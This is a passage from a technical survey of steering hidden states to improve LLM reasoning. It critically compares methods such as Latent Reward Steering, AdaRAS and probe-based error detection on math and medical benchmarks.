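where $\pi^v$ is the steered model. The vector thus learns to make the model, without a hint, write more as it would with one. Whether the attempts are correct plays no part in this step. GRPO then updates the weights on all eight attempts, and the whole procedure takes about 1.5 times as long as GRPO alone. In use, the software adds the final vector at every token.

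The table shows average pass@8 on four sets of competition problems, in percent.

| Model | GRPO | ASH, vector removed | ASH, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.7 | 35.7 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.5 | 51.3 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.3 | 30.5 | 35.2 |

Most of the improvement over GRPO disappears without the vector, so the weights alone improved little more than they would have under ordinary training. On the training problems, the vector recovered about half of the performance the model lost without hints. These are pass@8 figures, so a user who takes a single answer may see a different gain.

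### Recovering from a planted error

None of these experiments isolates the moment when a model detects a mistake. To create such moments, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution with an arithmetic error in it, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and placed it at the start of a model's trace. The model continued from there and gave its answer. The researchers graded the conclusion of the trace and the final answer separately.

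Three models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces corrected the error in the trace of a GSM8K problem less than 6% of the time. In 55% to 78% of cases, the trace ended in a wrong result but the final answer was right. In one example, the trace concludes that the answer is 20 dollars, and the model then gives the correct answer, 18. Qwen3-4B corrected the trace openly in 43% of cases and recovered silently in another 20%.

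Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. They wrote new problems to test whether the models had memorized the benchmark, and hid the question to test whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the problem afresh. Silent recovery persisted in both tests. But neither test rules out the simpler explanation that the models repeat the calculation while writing their answers. The planted line still contains 3 and 4, so a model can get 7 this way without having detected that 6 was wrong.

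Models rarely recover this way from their own mistakes. On ordinary GSM8K problems, only about 5% to 11% of the traces with a wrong conclusion led to a right answer. This is probably because the model would not normally make the planted error, so it gets the step right the second time, whereas it tends to repeat its own errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that changes of style in planted text, as well as wrong content, can impair recovery.

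Phan and colleagues looked for a direction for error detection using 1,000 GSM8K training problems that a model answered correctly both with and without a planted error. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the final answer, then subtracted the averages for ordinary runs from those for runs with planted errors. The resulting *critique vector* promotes words such as "wait", "nope" and "wrongly". A probe distinguished the two kinds of run almost perfectly, but they also differ in who wrote the opening of the trace. The researchers also found differences between runs that recovered from a planted error and runs that did not, which suggests that the hidden states carry information about recovery. However, the vector comes from comparing planted runs with ordinary ones, so it may mix error detection with a reaction to unfamiliar text.

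On the altered GSM8K problems with planted errors, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The vector also helped models review solutions from ProcessBench. They found about 5% more of the errors in wrong solutions, although Qwen3-4B also flagged slightly more of the correct solutions as wrong.

The benefit was much smaller on ordinary problems. Across four models and four benchmarks, adding the vector raised accuracy in seven of the 16 combinations, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two. Several of the gains amount to one more AIME problem solved. The largest gain that looks reliable is from 57.7% to 62.9%, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, but the 57.7% baseline conflicts with the 96% that the same paper reports for that model elsewhere.

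Phan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the modest gains. The vector comes from simple arithmetic slips, while errors on AIME often reflect missing knowledge. The software also adds the vector at every step, including steps that need no correction. Other error signals may not work for steering at all. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) could read an error signal from hidden states but could not use it to repair the trace.

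## Correcting hidden states with a learned reward

In *Latent Reward Steering* (LRS), Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a learned reward to decide when to steer and in which direction, instead of adding the same vector at every step. LRS scores the hidden state at each token. If the score is low, LRS moves the state in the direction that raises the score fastest, and the model continues from there. One argument for this flexibility comes from Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, who could read correctness from a tiny model with an AUROC of about 0.94 but found no fixed direction that reliably improved its reasoning.

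### From a score to a correction

The main model is Open-Reasoner-7B, which Venhoff and colleagues called ORZ-7B and used as a guide for one of their hybrids. LRS reuses their SAE, which turns the hidden state at layer 20 into a code of ten numbers. Each number roughly corresponds to a kind of activity, such as doing algebra or checking a constraint.

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, the reward model, on the codes from finished traces. As in STEP, each label depends only on whether the trace ended in a correct answer. The reward model learned from whole sequences of codes, but to save time, it scores only the current token's code $z$ during generation. The researchers list this mismatch as a limitation.

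LRS steers at a token if

$$R(z^{(0)}) < 0.9 \quad \text{or} \quad c < 0.72,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $z^{(0)}$ the code before any change, and $c$ the probability that the model gave to its top choice for the previous token. This rule is the *gate*. When it opens, the software takes $K$ steps of gradient ascent on the code:

$$z^{(k+1)} = z^{(k)} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla R(z^{(k)})}{\lVert \nabla R(z^{(k)})\rVert + \varepsilon}.$$

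The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Dividing by the gradient's length means that each step moves the code by a distance of $\alpha$, however steep the reward is. The SAE's decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$, then converts the change back into a change in the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \big(z^{(K)} - z^{(0)}\big)\,W_{\text{dec}} .$$

Suppose the model in the shopping problem has just written "6 × 5 =". To keep the arithmetic short, let the code have two numbers instead of ten, and let the reward be $R(z) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(3z_1 - 4z_2 + 1)$. Its gradient always points along $(3, -4)$, which has length 5, so the direction of each step is $(0.6, -0.8)$. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $K = 2$, the code changes as follows:

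| Stage | Code | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.50 |
| After one step | (0.35, 0.20) | 0.78 |
| After two steps | (0.50, 0.00) | 0.92 |

The starting score of 0.50 is below 0.9, so the gate opens. The total change is $(0.3, -0.4)$, and the new hidden state is $h' = h + 0.3\,d_1 - 0.4\,d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the decoder's directions for the two features. The part of the hidden state that the SAE doesn't capture stays the same. With a starting score of 0.95, LRS would still have steered if the previous token's probability had been below 0.72.

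The correction in LRS is always a mixture of ten fixed steering vectors, whose strengths the software recalculates at each token. It may make the model more likely to calculate or check, but the procedure doesn't contain the fact that six times five is thirty, so the model still has to work out the right number itself.

### What the gate prevents

The table gives the 7B model's accuracy in percent. IneqMath is a set of inequality problems. "Five examples" means the prompt also contained five solved problems.

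| Benchmark | Problems | No steering | "Step by step" prompt | Five examples | LRS without the gate | LRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 79.4 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 38.4 | 30.8 | 39.4 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
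| IneqMath | 100 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |

Without the gate, steering lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and AMC23. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, ungated steering lowered accuracy on five of the six benchmarks, while gated steering raised it on all six. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports similar harm in a different task, where steering at every token made a model give up on problems it could solve. A gate controlled by a probe limited the harm.

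The gate is not very selective, though. In a sample of 200 problems, it opened at 27.9% of tokens, or about 725 times per problem. Traces with right answers still received 526 corrections on average, compared with 924 for traces with wrong answers.

### Answers repaired and answers broken

Li and colleagues also compared 398 pairs of traces, with and without steering. This total matches the number of problems in the five benchmarks other than MATH-500. LRS turned a wrong answer into a right one in 17.3% of the pairs (69) and a right answer into a wrong one in 7.8% (31). Without steering, the model had solved 140 of these problems, so LRS corrected 27% of the wrong answers and spoiled 22% of the right ones.

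If steering had only produced different attempts of the same quality, repairs and breakages would have been about equally common. A ratio of 69 to 31 would be good evidence of a real benefit if the researchers had fixed the method's settings in advance, but they used a different combination of step count and step size for each of these five benchmarks. The 7B model's code moves by at most 0.59 per token on AIME 2024 (two steps of 0.295) but can move by 3.96 on AIME 2025 (three steps of 1.32). It is hard to see why two years of the same contest would need such different corrections. The paper also plots accuracy on AIME 2024 against steering strength, which suggests that test scores guided the choice of settings.

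Such tuning can create large gains on a small benchmark. The improvement on AIME 2024 is three problems, from five to eight out of 30. If steering only reshuffled which problems the model solves, with a one-in-six chance on each, a single setting would get eight or more right 11% of the time, but at least one of ten independent settings would do so 70% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes such luck rarer, but the gain on MATH-500 is still better evidence. On that benchmark, LRS solved 22 more problems than the unsteered model and 12 more than the better of the two prompts.

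On other benchmarks, prompting performs about as well as LRS. With five examples in the prompt, the model solved 26 of the AMC23 problems, two more than with LRS, and came within two questions of its LRS score on GPQA-Diamond.

Li and colleagues cut traces off at 4,000 tokens, which may have held back the unsteered model. Venhoff and colleagues measured 87.6% for the same model on MATH500 without steering, more than LRS reaches here, although they also used a different prompt. LRS took 156 seconds per problem, 35% longer than the 115 seconds without steering, for traces of the same average length. Li and colleagues do not compare LRS with a majority vote, which would take much more time because it needs at least three attempts. A fairer comparison would give the unsteered model the extra 35% of time to write longer traces.

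There is also reason to doubt that a higher score means a better state. On MATH-500, the ten features' maximum values ranged from 0.22 to 0.58, so a code with all ten at their maximum would have a length of only 1.31. The average correction was nearly that long, at 1.24, and can easily move a code outside the range on which the reward model was trained. Gao and colleagues found that optimizing hard against a learned reward eventually makes results worse, and accuracy on AIME 2024 likewise peaked at moderate correction strengths. A useful control would apply random changes of the same size at the same tokens, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

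In one of their examples of a successful repair, the task is to count the ways nine people can choose among three ice-cream flavors when every flavor is chosen, more people choose chocolate than vanilla, and more choose vanilla than strawberry. It matters who chooses which flavor. The unsteered model kept only the split 5, 3, 1 and rejected 6, 2, 1 and 4, 3, 2, which also satisfy the conditions. With steering, it counted all three splits and got the right total, 2,016. GPT-4o labeled the traces afterward, and the share in which it found course corrections was 20 percentage points higher with steering than without.

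In another example, the steered model correctly concludes that an expression is at most 1, but its proof wrongly assumes that if three numbers add up to 3, each has a cube root of at most 1. One of the numbers could be 1.7, which has a cube root above 1. The final-answer labels used to train the reward model count such a trace as a success.

The corrections raised the same feature in all five examples that the researchers analyze in detail. They associate this feature with carrying out algebra, but one of the examples is a chemistry question with no algebra in it. Much of the correction may therefore be the same everywhere, and a fixed vector with the same gate might work nearly as well.

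### Predicting failure before the first word

AdaRAS, described in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026), decides whether to steer once, before the model writes anything, rather than at every token as LRS does. While the model processes the question, a classifier uses its activations to predict whether the model will fail, with an AUROC of 0.83 on AIME problems. AdaRAS steers only if the classifier predicts failure. A classifier that detects only difficulty is good enough for this purpose, since the aim is to leave easy problems alone.

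The steering acts on single neurons in the feed-forward blocks. The researchers take 15 problems, collect four right and four wrong traces for each, and compute the difference in each neuron's average activation:

$$S_i = \bar a_i^{\,\text{right}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{wrong}} .$$

They keep only neurons whose average is positive in one group and negative in the other. From these, they choose the 50 with the largest differences (about 0.03% of all neurons) and add $\alpha S_i$ to each. For example, a neuron that averages 0.4 in right traces and −0.2 in wrong ones has $S_i = 0.6$, so with $\alpha = 0.3$ they add 0.18 to it at every token.

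The main results are for Qwen3-1.7B. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of problems solved because the AIME test sets are small.

| Method | AIME 2024 (23 problems) | AIME 2025 (22 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 9 |
| Random neurons | 8 | 6 |
| AdaRAS without the gate | 13 | 10 |
| AdaRAS | 14 | 12 |
| Majority vote over four attempts | 11 | 11 |
| Best of four attempts, chosen by a verifier | 7 | 9 |

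The reported gains of more than 13 points amount to three problems on each test, and the gate accounts for one of the three on the first test and two on the second. AdaRAS beat a majority vote over four attempts by three problems on one test and one on the other, while adding only about a tenth of a second per problem. LRS lacks this kind of comparison, but these leads are too small to settle which method is better. On larger sets, AdaRAS gained 1.6 points on MATH-500, 0.8 on GSM8K and 5.3 on 150 older AIME problems.

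The AIME gains look fragile in two of the paper's own checks. When the phrase "Let's think step by step" was removed from the prompt, the unsteered model solved 7 problems instead of 11 on AIME 2024, and 11 instead of 9 on AIME 2025. With the same change, AdaRAS solved 10 and 11, so it made no difference on AIME 2025.

The other check replaces *greedy decoding*, in which the model always writes its most likely token, with sampling. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results, and Li and colleagues used it throughout. The table gives Dong and colleagues' results, averaged over four runs, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model sampling with its developers' recommended settings.

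| Test | Greedy | Greedy with AdaRAS | Sampled | Sampled with AdaRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.5% | 65.2% | 60.9% | 62.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.6% | 77.3% | 75.0% | 76.1% |

Sampling without steering achieved half of the gain that AdaRAS had produced under greedy decoding on AIME 2024, and most of it on AIME 2025. Adding AdaRAS to sampling then gained only about one more point. Steering may therefore have mainly corrected errors caused by greedy decoding. The same could be true of LRS, and testing it with ordinary sampling would show this.

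*SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) decides when to steer by slightly disturbing the input and measuring how strongly the hidden states respond, rather than by predicting failure. It steers the model on hard problems where the response is weak for a prompt of that length, using a direction computed from problems that the model solves with a strong response. On MATH-500, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 82.4% to 85.6% at the best steering strength. All eight strengths tested improved on the unsteered model, and a random direction reached only 82.6%, so neither choosing the best strength nor simply disturbing the hidden states explains the whole gain.

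SPARK also shows that the safe range of correction strengths can be narrow. For a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, a strength of 0.25 raised accuracy from 85.4% to 86.4%. A strength of 1.0 lowered accuracy to 32.0% and nearly doubled the length of the model's traces. The Qwen3 models had tolerated strengths of up to 4.

### Back toward the path of successful traces

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, compare each reasoning trace with the average path of correct ones. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps and recorded the hidden state just before each step. The hidden states of correct and incorrect traces were similar at first and diverged near the end. Just before the answer, a classifier could tell them apart with an AUROC of up to 0.87.

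They first used this classifier to decide when to insert a phrase that made the model continue reasoning just as it was about to answer. Inserting "Wait, let me double check" every time lowered accuracy by 30.5 points. Inserting it only on the problems the classifier selected, about 12% of them, lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. A plainer insertion, which just began another step, lowered accuracy by 1.6 points when used every time and raised it by 0.9 when used selectively. The selective version corrected 26 of the 90 wrong traces that the classifier had flagged, leaving most of them wrong, and broke 14 right ones flagged by mistake.

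Their second method corrects the trace earlier. After compressing the hidden states to 128 numbers, the researchers compute the average state of correct traces at each step, $\mu_j$. For a new trace with state $z_j$ at step $j$, they measure the deviation at that step and the total of the earlier ones:

$$\delta_j = \lVert z_j - \mu_j \rVert, \qquad D_j = \sum_{i<j} \delta_i .$$

If either the deviation at a single step or the total deviation so far exceeds its threshold, the software nudges the state toward $\mu_j$. Checking the total catches gradual drift. With hypothetical thresholds of 5 for a single step and 7 for the total, deviations of 2, 3 and 3 would each pass, but their sum of 8 would trigger a correction at the fourth step.

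Sun and colleagues report the results by the number of steps in the original solution. The numbers of problems below follow from their percentages.

| Steps | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 978 | 87.2% | 86.8% | 28 | 32 |
| 6 | 171 | 75.4% | 83.0% | 14 | 1 |
| 7 | 65 | 67.7% | 75.4% | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 31 | 77.4% | 74.2% | 1 | 2 |
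| All | 1,245 | 84.3% | 85.4% | 49 | 36 |

The paper emphasizes the gains of almost 8 points on problems with six or seven steps, where the method corrected 20 wrong answers and made only 2 right answers wrong. Across all problems, the gain is about 1 point. The method can't be limited to the favorable cases, because the number of steps in a solution is unknown until the model has written it.

The average path is also specific to one kind of problem. Many correct solutions on GSM8K resemble one another, but a hard problem may have several good solutions that pass through very different states. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500 and to 0.64 on a test of general knowledge, so a gate built on GSM8K would need new training data before use elsewhere.

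### Refining the state before writing

Another approach adjusts the hidden states before the model writes anything and does without a written trace. Hsu and Yao (2026), in *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, add small networks to Gemma-2B that change its last-layer hidden states up to three times. One network chooses the number of rounds, and another chooses a direction $v_t$ and a step size $\alpha_t$ for each:

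$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \alpha_t v_t .$$

In training, each round earns a reward equal to the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer $y^*$, minus a small charge for computation:

$$r_t = \log p(y^* \mid h_{t+1}) - \log p(y^* \mid h_t) - 0.02 .$$

For example, a round that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 receives a reward of $0.18 - 0.02 = 0.16$. A final network combines a summary of these rounds with the original hidden states, and the model answers from the result. Unlike LRS, this method, ReLAR, also trains the model's own weights.

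On PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts, ReLAR reached 77.7%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On GSM8K it reached 68.5%, compared with 48.5%. A version with a fixed number of rounds and no learned direction achieved about three quarters of each gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on adapting the correction to the question. The fine-tuned baseline on PubMedQA was weak, since Gemma-2B with five examples in its prompt reached 73.5%.

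ReLAR's main advantage is speed. It took 0.14 seconds per PubMedQA question, while writing out the reasoning took 9 seconds and gave 64.7% accuracy. Hsu and Yao do not report this comparison for GSM8K, where written steps should matter more. ReLAR also produces no written steps that a person or a process reward model could check to find the mistake behind a wrong answer.

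## Errors that can be read but not repaired

LRS and AdaRAS raised accuracy on at least some tests, but Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using a probe that detects wrong traces and report that all four failed. They conclude that the error signal in the hidden states is *diagnostic* and not *causal*, meaning that it can be used to detect errors but not to correct them.

### Four uses of one probe

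The probe is a logistic regression, trained on 100 problems from MATH-500 and tested on 200 others, that reads the hidden state at the last token of a finished trace. For Qwen2.5-3B, its AUROC for detecting wrong traces was 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five samples and 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. That stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces, barely below the 4.87 for right ones.

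The table shows accuracy (in percent) from the researchers' attempts to raise it using the hidden states. Each test has its own baseline.

| Use | Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | None | 53 | 60 |
| | Best strength | 56 | 64 |
| | Highest strength | 47 | 64 |
| Choosing among 12 traces | Random choice | 56 | 72 |
| | Probe | 62 | 70 |
| | Majority vote | 75 | 75 |
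| | Perfect chooser | 88 | 91 |
| Self-correction | None | 60 | 70 |
| | Revise every answer | 57 | 67 |
| | Revise only wrong answers | 61 | 71 |
| Patching | None | 65 | 33 |
| | Replace with states from a correct trace | 35 | 33 |
| | Half-and-half blend | 0 | 7 |
| | Subtract the error direction | 65 | 47 |

For steering, the researchers scaled the probe's weights to a direction $\hat w$ of length 1 and subtracted the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

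$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w .$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component along $\hat w$, while $\alpha = 8$ turns a component of 1 into −7. At $\alpha = 8$, the 3B model's accuracy fell by 6 points and the 7B model's rose by 4, the largest gain in the test. The probe was also trained on rescaled values. If the researchers applied its weights to the raw hidden state, as their sample code does, the steering did not remove exactly the signal the probe uses.

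When used to choose among 12 traces, the probe did much worse than a majority vote, whereas STEP's scorer had improved a vote by weighting it. One likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on one trace per problem, so its scores may mostly reflect how hard a problem is. They checked this on problems with both right and wrong traces. The 3B model's wrong traces averaged an error score of 0.48 and its right ones 0.28, but on only 18 problems. For a 14B model, the averages were 0.50 and 0.45.

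The 3-point loss in self-correction comes from asking the model to revise every answer, so it is weak evidence about the probe. Asking for revisions only where the answer was known to be wrong raised accuracy by 1 point. Even a perfect detector would therefore have helped very little here, because the model rarely fixed an answer it was told to reconsider.

### What a failed patch can show

*Activation patching* copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. In the standard form described in *Weight Patching* (2026), researchers copy one component's state from a successful run into a failed one and measure how much of the correct behavior returns. If it returns, something in the copied state causes the difference between the two runs.

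Yuan and colleagues took problems that the model sometimes solved and blended states from a correct trace into a new attempt:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{wrong}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{correct}} .$$

They consider this the strongest test of whether the signal is causal, and the 3B model's accuracy fell to zero at $\alpha = 0.5$. But a hidden state contains much more than an error signal, including what the model is about to write. Suppose that in a correct trace for the shopping problem, the model has just written "12 + 30 =", so its hidden state makes "42" the likely next token. In another attempt, the same position may fall in the middle of "six notebooks cost". Copying the state there would push the model to write "42" next, whatever role the error signal plays.

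Replacing the states completely did less damage than blending them equally: accuracy was 35% with replacement and 0% with blending. This suggests that blending itself caused the damage, since the average of two states may not resemble any state the model normally produces.

Patching can repair errors when the two runs match more closely. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) copied a state between two runs of the same prompt, at the first step of the answer. This corrected 8 of 24 hallucinated answers, while a state from a different prompt corrected 6 of 48, a difference just short of statistical significance. Patching still corrupted right answers 2.6 times as often as it corrected wrong ones. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) copied states from the model's processing of the prompt, before it wrote anything. At least one of the patches tried, across many layers and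 components, worked for 52% of the failures to follow one class of instructions and 31% of the failures to follow another. A user who didn't know which patch to apply would repair fewer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied a state from a reasoning trace into the end of the prompt in a run that answers directly, which also avoids disrupting a half-written sentence.

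Results are harder to interpret when patching fails to repair an error. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found no single layer where patching restored the correct answer, and notes that the process could be spread over many layers or the test could have missed a local one. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) draws a similarly limited conclusion from patching tests that did not isolate a compact mechanism.

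The intervention in the last row of the table comes closer to testing the signal itself, because it changes only the error direction. It left the 3B model at 65% and raised the 7B model from 33% to 47%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 23 problems for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model, so the increase may be only two problems. That is too small to establish that the signal has a causal role, but it doesn't support the claim that it has none.

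### What the probe may have detected

A hidden state in Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers, and the probe was trained on only 100 traces. Many different sets of weights can separate so few examples, and most need not correspond to anything the model uses. For example, if two numbers in a hidden state always rise together, a probe can read either one. If it reads the first but only the second affects the next token, steering along the first will change the probe's score without changing the answer.

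Detection also varied widely, with cross-validated AUROC on the 100 training problems ranging from 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.98 for Qwen2.5-72B. The 72B model solved only 33% of these problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model, which suggests that the 512-token limit cut off many of the larger model's traces. A trace that ends before the answer counts as wrong, and a probe that reads the last token could easily detect it. Part of the high AUROC may therefore come from detecting unfinished traces.

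Yuan and colleagues also found that a probe could predict failure after the first step with an AUROC of 0.79, while a text classifier reached 0.59. They infer that the model's hidden state contains information about the failure that its text does not show. But the text classifier was given only the step, whereas the hidden state also depends on the question, so the probe may have detected how difficult the question was. Subhnil and colleagues' text classifier, which used features of the whole trace, nearly matched their probe.

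A probe that detects a mistake may not predict whether the final answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong values in chains of two to four arithmetic problems, where each result feeds into the next. Their probe identified chains containing a planted error with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all five models. But it was no better than chance at predicting which planted errors would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53).

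Goel and colleagues then had the model redo the step before each alarm. The probe's alarm rate on these chains fell from nearly 100% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not improve accordingly. They take this as evidence that the signal is not the immediate cause of wrong answers. However, redoing the planted step could not have helped much, because most failures had other causes. The models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the chains that had no planted error, and planting one lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points.

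### Repairs and breakages in medical questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports a larger test, using Llama-3.1-8B and 1,273 medical exam questions. It focuses on *overthinking*, defined as a wrong trace for a question that the model gets right in at least six of ten attempts. A probe distinguished these traces from other wrong ones with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other", so the signal is real but weak.

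Liu computed steering vectors from the difference between right and wrong traces. One vector represented what all types of failure have in common, and applying it to every question lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Vectors aimed at a particular type of failure had almost no effect. None of the 29 configurations of fixed steering reliably improved accuracy.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a different medical task, recognizing patient messages that need urgent attention. Qwen2.5-7B missed 79 of 144 hazards, although a probe could tell hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers steered the model along the difference between hazards it had caught and those it had missed. The table shows repairs and breakages in both studies. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from Liu's percentages.

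| Study | Change to the hidden states | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Shared vector, every question | 125 | 279 |
| Liu | Vector for the type of failure | 142 | 144 |
| Liu | Erasing the overthinking direction | 131 | 177 |
| Liu | Small trained network | 140 | 104 |
| Basu and colleagues | Steering at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Basu and colleagues | Steering at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

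The targeted vectors changed many answers but broke as many as they fixed. Strong steering worked better in the hazard task, where the model detected 15 more hazards overall. These counts exclude the harmless cases, where steering toward reporting hazards could raise false alarms. Basu and colleagues also increased the values of 20 hazard-related SAE features, but this changed no detections.

Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions, in a smaller test on 300 questions, made almost no difference on average. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction, so the error signal may not be merely diagnostic. Liu suggests that information about the failure shares the direction with information needed to answer the question, so a push either way along it disturbs both. If so, the direction could affect the answer and still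 be useless for correcting errors.

Reading the hidden states was more useful than changing them. A related probe, trained to separate right from wrong traces, had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, compared with 0.569 for the best measure based on token probabilities. When the model answered only the 60% of questions with the highest probe scores, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Using the probe to choose among ten traces gave 70.7% accuracy on all the questions, 5.3 points more than a single attempt, so the failure Yuan and colleagues saw with this kind of selection is not general. A majority vote over the same ten traces did slightly better, at 72.7%.

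### Removing checks without knowing which ones matter

Steering can strongly affect how a model reasons without making it more accurate. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used it to make Qwen3 models recheck their work less. The method starts with a *natural language autoencoder*, a pair of models in which one describes a hidden state in words and the other rebuilds the state from the description. It works as follows:

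1. Take 35 points in one correct trace where the model is about to start a check, and have the first model describe the hidden state at each.
2. Replace the part of the description that predicts what comes next with a prediction that the solution will continue.
3. Rebuild the state from both versions, and average the differences into one steering direction.
4. On new problems, add this direction at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

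| Test | Model size | Accuracy before | Change in points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 90.3% | −0.8 | 45.8% |
| MATH-500 | 1.7B | 91.2% | −3.1 | 31.3% |
| Competition problems | 1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| Competition problems | 8B | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| Competition problems | 30B | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| Competition problems | 235B | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

On GSM8K, a prompt asking for a concise solution cut token use by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy, so steering added little. On competition problems, the same prompt cut token use by less and lowered accuracy more.

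Vitenko examined 43,539 checks by making the model answer just before and just after each one. Only 1.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 1.2% did the opposite. The answer was right both times in 41% of checks and wrong both times in 56%. A method that skipped only the checks that changed nothing could save most of the tokens without reducing accuracy.

A probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether a useful check was about to start, so it seemed able to guide when to suspend steering. Vitenko used it as a gate that suspended steering when the probe's score was high. The gate reached 86.8% accuracy and saved 20.1% of tokens, while suspending steering equally often at random reached 87.8% and saved 29.5%.

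The gate failed because useful checks are rare. Out of 1,000 paragraph breaks, about five come just before a useful check. The gate was set to open at the 100 breaks with the highest scores, but these include only about two of the five. It preserved twice as many useful checks as random suspension, but also 2.6 times as many unnecessary ones. Computing the direction only from unnecessary checks did not help either, because directions computed from useful and unnecessary checks were almost identical.

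Reversing the steering direction raised the number of checks per trace from 29 to 53, with no clear change in accuracy. The direction therefore controls checking, but the extra checks did not repair more errors.

### Why other studies report gains

Successful methods may work because they fit the correction to the current state, as LRS does at each token. Liu's results give this some support. The small trained network computes a different correction for each hidden state and gained 2.8 points, whereas no fixed vector gave a reliable gain. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), replacing an adaptive correction with a fixed vector lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) reports that steering without matching the direction to the current state reduced pass@4 by up to 5% in relative terms.

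These differences are modest, and fixed vectors can also work well. Sinii and colleagues trained fixed vectors with RLVR and recovered nearly all the benefit of full fine-tuning. How researchers obtain the vector may matter more than whether it is fixed. *ChainSearch* (2026) distinguishes between directions taken from a classifier or class averages and directions optimized directly while the model's weights stay frozen. Yuan and colleagues, like Liu, mostly used classifiers and averages, which are chosen to separate right traces from wrong ones, whereas training a vector on the reward selects it for its effect on the answers.

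Gating explains less. In Liu's main test the model began with about 829 right answers and 444 wrong ones, so an ungated correction had to repair wrong answers at almost twice the rate it broke right ones just to leave accuracy unchanged. In a test on 300 questions, a fixed vector repaired 39 answers and broke 63. Various gates controlled by a probe reduced the number broken to between 31 and 46, but the number repaired stayed about the same, at 35 to 45, and none of the gates gave a reliable gain. The gates were also poorly calibrated during generation. The probe gave most tokens less than a 50% chance of leading to a right answer, so a gate with that threshold steered at 93% of tokens.

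Differences in test size probably explain many of the apparent successes on small benchmarks. Suppose steering has no real benefit and flips the results of eight out of 30 problems, in either direction at random. The standard deviation of the net change is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8 problems, which is 9 percentage points. A gain of three AIME problems, like those for LRS, could therefore easily be due to chance. Liu's targeted steering flipped 286 results on a test of 1,273 questions, which gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{286}$, or about 17 questions, but only 1.3 percentage points.

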